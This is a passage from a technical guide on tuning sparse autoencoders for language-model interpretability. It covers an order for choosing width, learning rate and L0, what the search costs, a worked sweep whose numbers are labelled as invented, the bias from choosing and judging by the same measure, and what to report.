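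To support using agreement between seeds, *Beyond SAEs* reports that agreement had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions on synthetic data. But the correlation pools several methods and 16 datasets of varying difficulty. Most methods recover the features and agree across seeds on easy data, and many do neither on hard data. These differences between datasets could produce a high correlation even if agreement were a poor guide to the best L0 on any one dataset, which is what someone tuning an SAE needs to find.

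Many papers reuse settings from earlier work, as Gadgil and colleagues did for Pythia-70M. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* kept one set of sparsity settings at every width, so that differences would come mainly from the width. But with a fixed L1 coefficient, L0 can change with the width, so some of those differences may come from L0. A reused coefficient also has the same effect only if the new code averages or sums the loss in the same way as the old code.

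The intended use of an SAE can sometimes determine how to choose its hyperparameters. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) used SAE latents to estimate causal effects from data that include text. Fewer active latents generally gave smaller errors, but with more active latents the confidence intervals contained the true effect more often (better coverage). The paper suggests deciding whether error or coverage matters more and setting k, the number of active latents, accordingly. It adds that the SAE is probably too narrow if the analysis selects nearly all the latents as relevant.

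### An order of work

No published rule covers all the settings, but the evidence so far suggests an order in which to choose them.

1. Fix the width by the compute and data available. The best learning rate and L0 both depend on it, so tuning them first would waste runs.
2. Tune the learning rate at a middling L0, such as 100 for a language model of Gemma 2 2B's size. Reconstruction error is a fair score here because L0 is the same in every run. A bad learning rate kills latents, which would distort every later comparison.
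3. Sweep L0 from high to low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that decoder overlap, c_dec, is most informative when L0 is too low, so the sweep can stop once c_dec has clearly started to climb. Each run should start from new random weights, but going downwards is also the safer direction for runs that reuse earlier ones.
4. Train the two best candidates again with new seeds, changing the data order as well as the initial weights.
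5. Score the finalists on tasks. Benchmarks are too noisy for fine adjustments, and saving them until last keeps at least one measure out of the earlier choices.

The sweep should extend above the expected L0. *Beyond SAEs* tested k = 60, 90 and 120 on synthetic data with 60 active features on average, and the best TopK SAE had k = 90 on 5 of the 16 datasets.

Because the settings affect one another, some results mean repeating an earlier step. Half and double the tuned learning rate are worth trying if the chosen L0 is far from the one used for tuning, or if one end of the sweep has many dead latents, as Lim and colleagues found at k = 256. With L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, a new learning rate can also change the L0 that a given sparsity coefficient produces, so the coefficient needs adjusting again. If the final candidates seem too narrow or too wide, the search returns to step 1, and both later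 sweeps need at least a few new runs.

### What the search costs

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that an SAE with 4,096 latents takes 15–20 minutes to train on SynthSAEBench with one H100, a high-end GPU. At that speed:

| Search | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid: 4 widths × 4 learning rates × 6 L0 values × 3 seeds | 288 | 72–96 |
| The same grid at one width | 72 | 18–24 |
| Staged search at one width: 4 learning rates, 6 L0 values, 2 new seeds for each of 2 finalists | 14 | 3.5–4.7 |

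The staged search needs about a twentieth of the runs in the full grid. Trying only one width cuts the number of runs by a factor of four, and tuning one setting at a time cuts it by a further factor of about five. The time estimate for the full grid is too low if any width exceeds 4,096 latents. If training time doubled with each doubling of width, a grid over 4,096, 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 latents would take 270–360 hours.

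SAEs for language models take longer to train. Gadgil and colleagues needed 11 hours and 7 minutes on an H100 to train one SAE for Gemma 2 2B on 800 million tokens. At that rate, 14 runs would take six and a half days on one GPU, and 288 runs would take more than four months.

The staged search can miss a good combination of settings that the full grid would find. Suppose a learning rate of 0.0004 is best at an L0 of 100, but an L0 of 400 needs 0.0001 to avoid dead latents. The staged search trains the SAE with an L0 of 400 at the wrong rate and discards it. It also uses a single seed until the last step, so an unlucky run can eliminate a good L0. Because it covers only one width, it can't show whether another width would be better, so repeating the L0 sweep at a second width is probably the best use of any spare compute.

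### An invented sweep in which the measures disagree

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher trains BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on a language model at six values of L0, using two seeds at each value because measuring agreement requires at least two runs. All columns except agreement come from the first seed.

| L0 | Explained variance | c_dec | Seed agreement | Probing, 5 latents | Dead latents |
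|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.72 | 0.0340 | 0.74 | 0.776 | 2% |
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.0262 | **0.78** | 0.791 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.0214 | 0.76 | **0.804** | 1% |
| 200 | 0.87 | **0.0186** | 0.72 | 0.801 | 2% |
| 400 | **0.90** | 0.0184 | 0.61 | 0.793 | 9% |
| 800 | 0.94 | 0.0189 | 0.42 | 0.780 | 31% |

Each measure selects a different L0, marked in bold. Seed agreement selects 50, probing selects 100, and the 90% rule selects 400. c_dec is also lowest at 400, but it varies by about 0.0003 between seeds here, so the elbow is at 200.

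It is better to use each measure to rule out hyperparameter values than to average the four recommendations, because the measures fail in different ways.

At 25 and 50, c_dec is far above its minimum, and it is most trustworthy there. The probing score at 50 is also 0.013 below its peak, more than the 0.008 that evaluation noise could plausibly explain. The high agreement between runs at 50 isn't enough to justify choosing it, since different runs can learn the same mixed latents.

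At 400, the low agreement might come from poor training, because 9% of the latents are dead. The researcher therefore retrains this SAE at half the learning rate. Dead latents fall to 2%, but the probing score rises only to 0.795, still 0.009 below the peak. The main remaining reason to prefer 400 is the 90% target, which is arbitrary, so the researcher rejects it. The researcher also rejects the SAE at 800, which does worse on probing and agreement and has no advantage in c_dec.

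This leaves 100 and 200, which are tied on probing. The researcher trains a third seed for each and scores all six SAEs. The averages are 0.801 and 0.802, so the two are still tied. The higher c_dec at 100 suggests that its decoder directions contain some mixing, which probing can't detect because it uses only the encoder. This makes 200 the better choice for steering, but 100 is defensible for reading through active latents by hand because there are half as many to read.

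Suppose the researcher wants to steer and picks 200. The last step is to score both 100 and 200 on RAVEL, which depends on the decoder and played no part in the choice. If 100 scores clearly higher, switching to it is reasonable, but RAVEL then becomes part of the selection and is no longer an independent check.

Based on this sweep, an L0 of 100–200 looks reasonable for this layer and width. The researcher chose 200 for steering, but the sweep does not establish that 200 is optimal.

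### Choosing and judging by the same measure

Choosing the SAE with the highest score and then reporting that score as evidence of quality can mislead for two reasons, which need different remedies.

The best measured score in a search is partly luck, so it tends to rise as more settings are tried. If every setting has a true probing score of 0.800 and measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.005, the best of six will average about 0.806 and the best of 72 about 0.812. A method that gets more attempts therefore has an unfair advantage. For Pythia-70M, *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* lists six values of k for TopK and at least 72 combinations for its new SAE type. Retraining the winning setting with new seeds and reporting only the new scores removes this advantage.

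Training with new seeds won't reveal that a measure favors the wrong hyperparameters. If a search for the highest agreement between runs selects hyperparameters that lead every run to the same mistake, further runs will make it too. Detecting the mistake requires a measure with different weaknesses.

*Beyond SAEs* shows the difficulty of comparing methods on a measure used to tune some of them. Its new method optimises the latent values separately for each input instead of using an encoder. The paper tuned this method and L1 SAEs partly for agreement between decoder directions, then used the same agreement to compare them with TopK-type SAEs, whose k came from the target L0. The new method led the strongest baseline by only 1.9% on this measure, so the selection rule may account for some of the lead. Its 13.3% lead in how well the latents' values agree is harder to explain that way. In a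 separate check using sparse probing with five latents, the new method scored 0.78 on Pythia-160M and TopK scored 0.80, so the new method's higher agreement didn't bring better detection of known concepts.

Jacquier and colleagues guarded against this problem. They chose the penalty weight by monosemanticity, then also reported class purity, which uses image labels that played no part in the selection. Purity rose in nearly every comparison, but it may be only partly independent of monosemanticity, since both scores tend to rise when latents fire on fewer images. For the vision transformer at k = 32, purity rose from 0.244 to 0.384, well above the limit of about 0.26 worked out earlier for a latent that fires on an average number of images, so many latents must have fired on far fewer.

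The second measure changed the conclusion for Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*. They repeatedly trained language models on the models' own output and fine-tuned an existing SAE to fit the changed models. On Pythia-160M, fine-tuning restored most of the lost reconstruction quality, and a classifier that used all the latents did about as well as in a control trained on real text. Classifiers limited to one or a few latents still did worse, because the information was present but spread over more latents. The pattern was less consistent on Gemma 2 2B.

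Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen with a linear autoencoder. Suppose latent z₁ carries a concept and z₂ carries something unrelated. Rotating the two decoder directions by 45 degrees replaces the latents with (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2. The reconstruction is identical, and a classifier given both new latents can recover z₁ by subtracting, but neither latent alone detects the concept as well as z₁ did. Sparsity rules out many such rotations in a real SAE, so the argument only shows that reconstruction can improve again while the individual latents stay degraded. Someone who used reconstruction both to tune the fine-tuning and to judge it would have missed the problem.

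### What to report

A reader can judge the choice of an SAE only if the report includes the alternatives. The most useful details are:

- every setting tried, including failed runs, and the selection rule, ideally written down before the sweep
- the width, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of training tokens
- the measured L0 on held-out data and, for L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, the coefficient and whether the code sums or averages each part of the loss
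- the full curves of explained variance, c_dec, agreement and task scores against L0, even where they disagree
- the number of seeds, what changed between them, and the spread of each score
- which measures influenced the choice and which served only as checks
- any settings that remained tied with the winner.

Agreement and dead latents also need definitions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three of the agreement measures described earlier. It counts a latent as alive if its encoder row and decoder direction have a cosine similarity above 0.1, while most papers count it as alive if it ever fires. The same SAE could have different numbers of live latents under these two definitions.

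Finally, the report should identify which of the repeated runs became the released SAE. Taking the first seed by default avoids another round of selection. Gadgil and colleagues propose keeping all the runs and averaging their reconstructions, which is equivalent to using one wide SAE that contains every run's latents. They combined eight runs on Gemma 2 2B, and the best single latent detected concepts more accurately than the best latent from one run on all four tasks they tried. But the combined SAE has about eight times as many active latents, many of them near-copies. Its TPP score fell from 0.096 to 0.016, probably because switching off one latent leaves its copies active.
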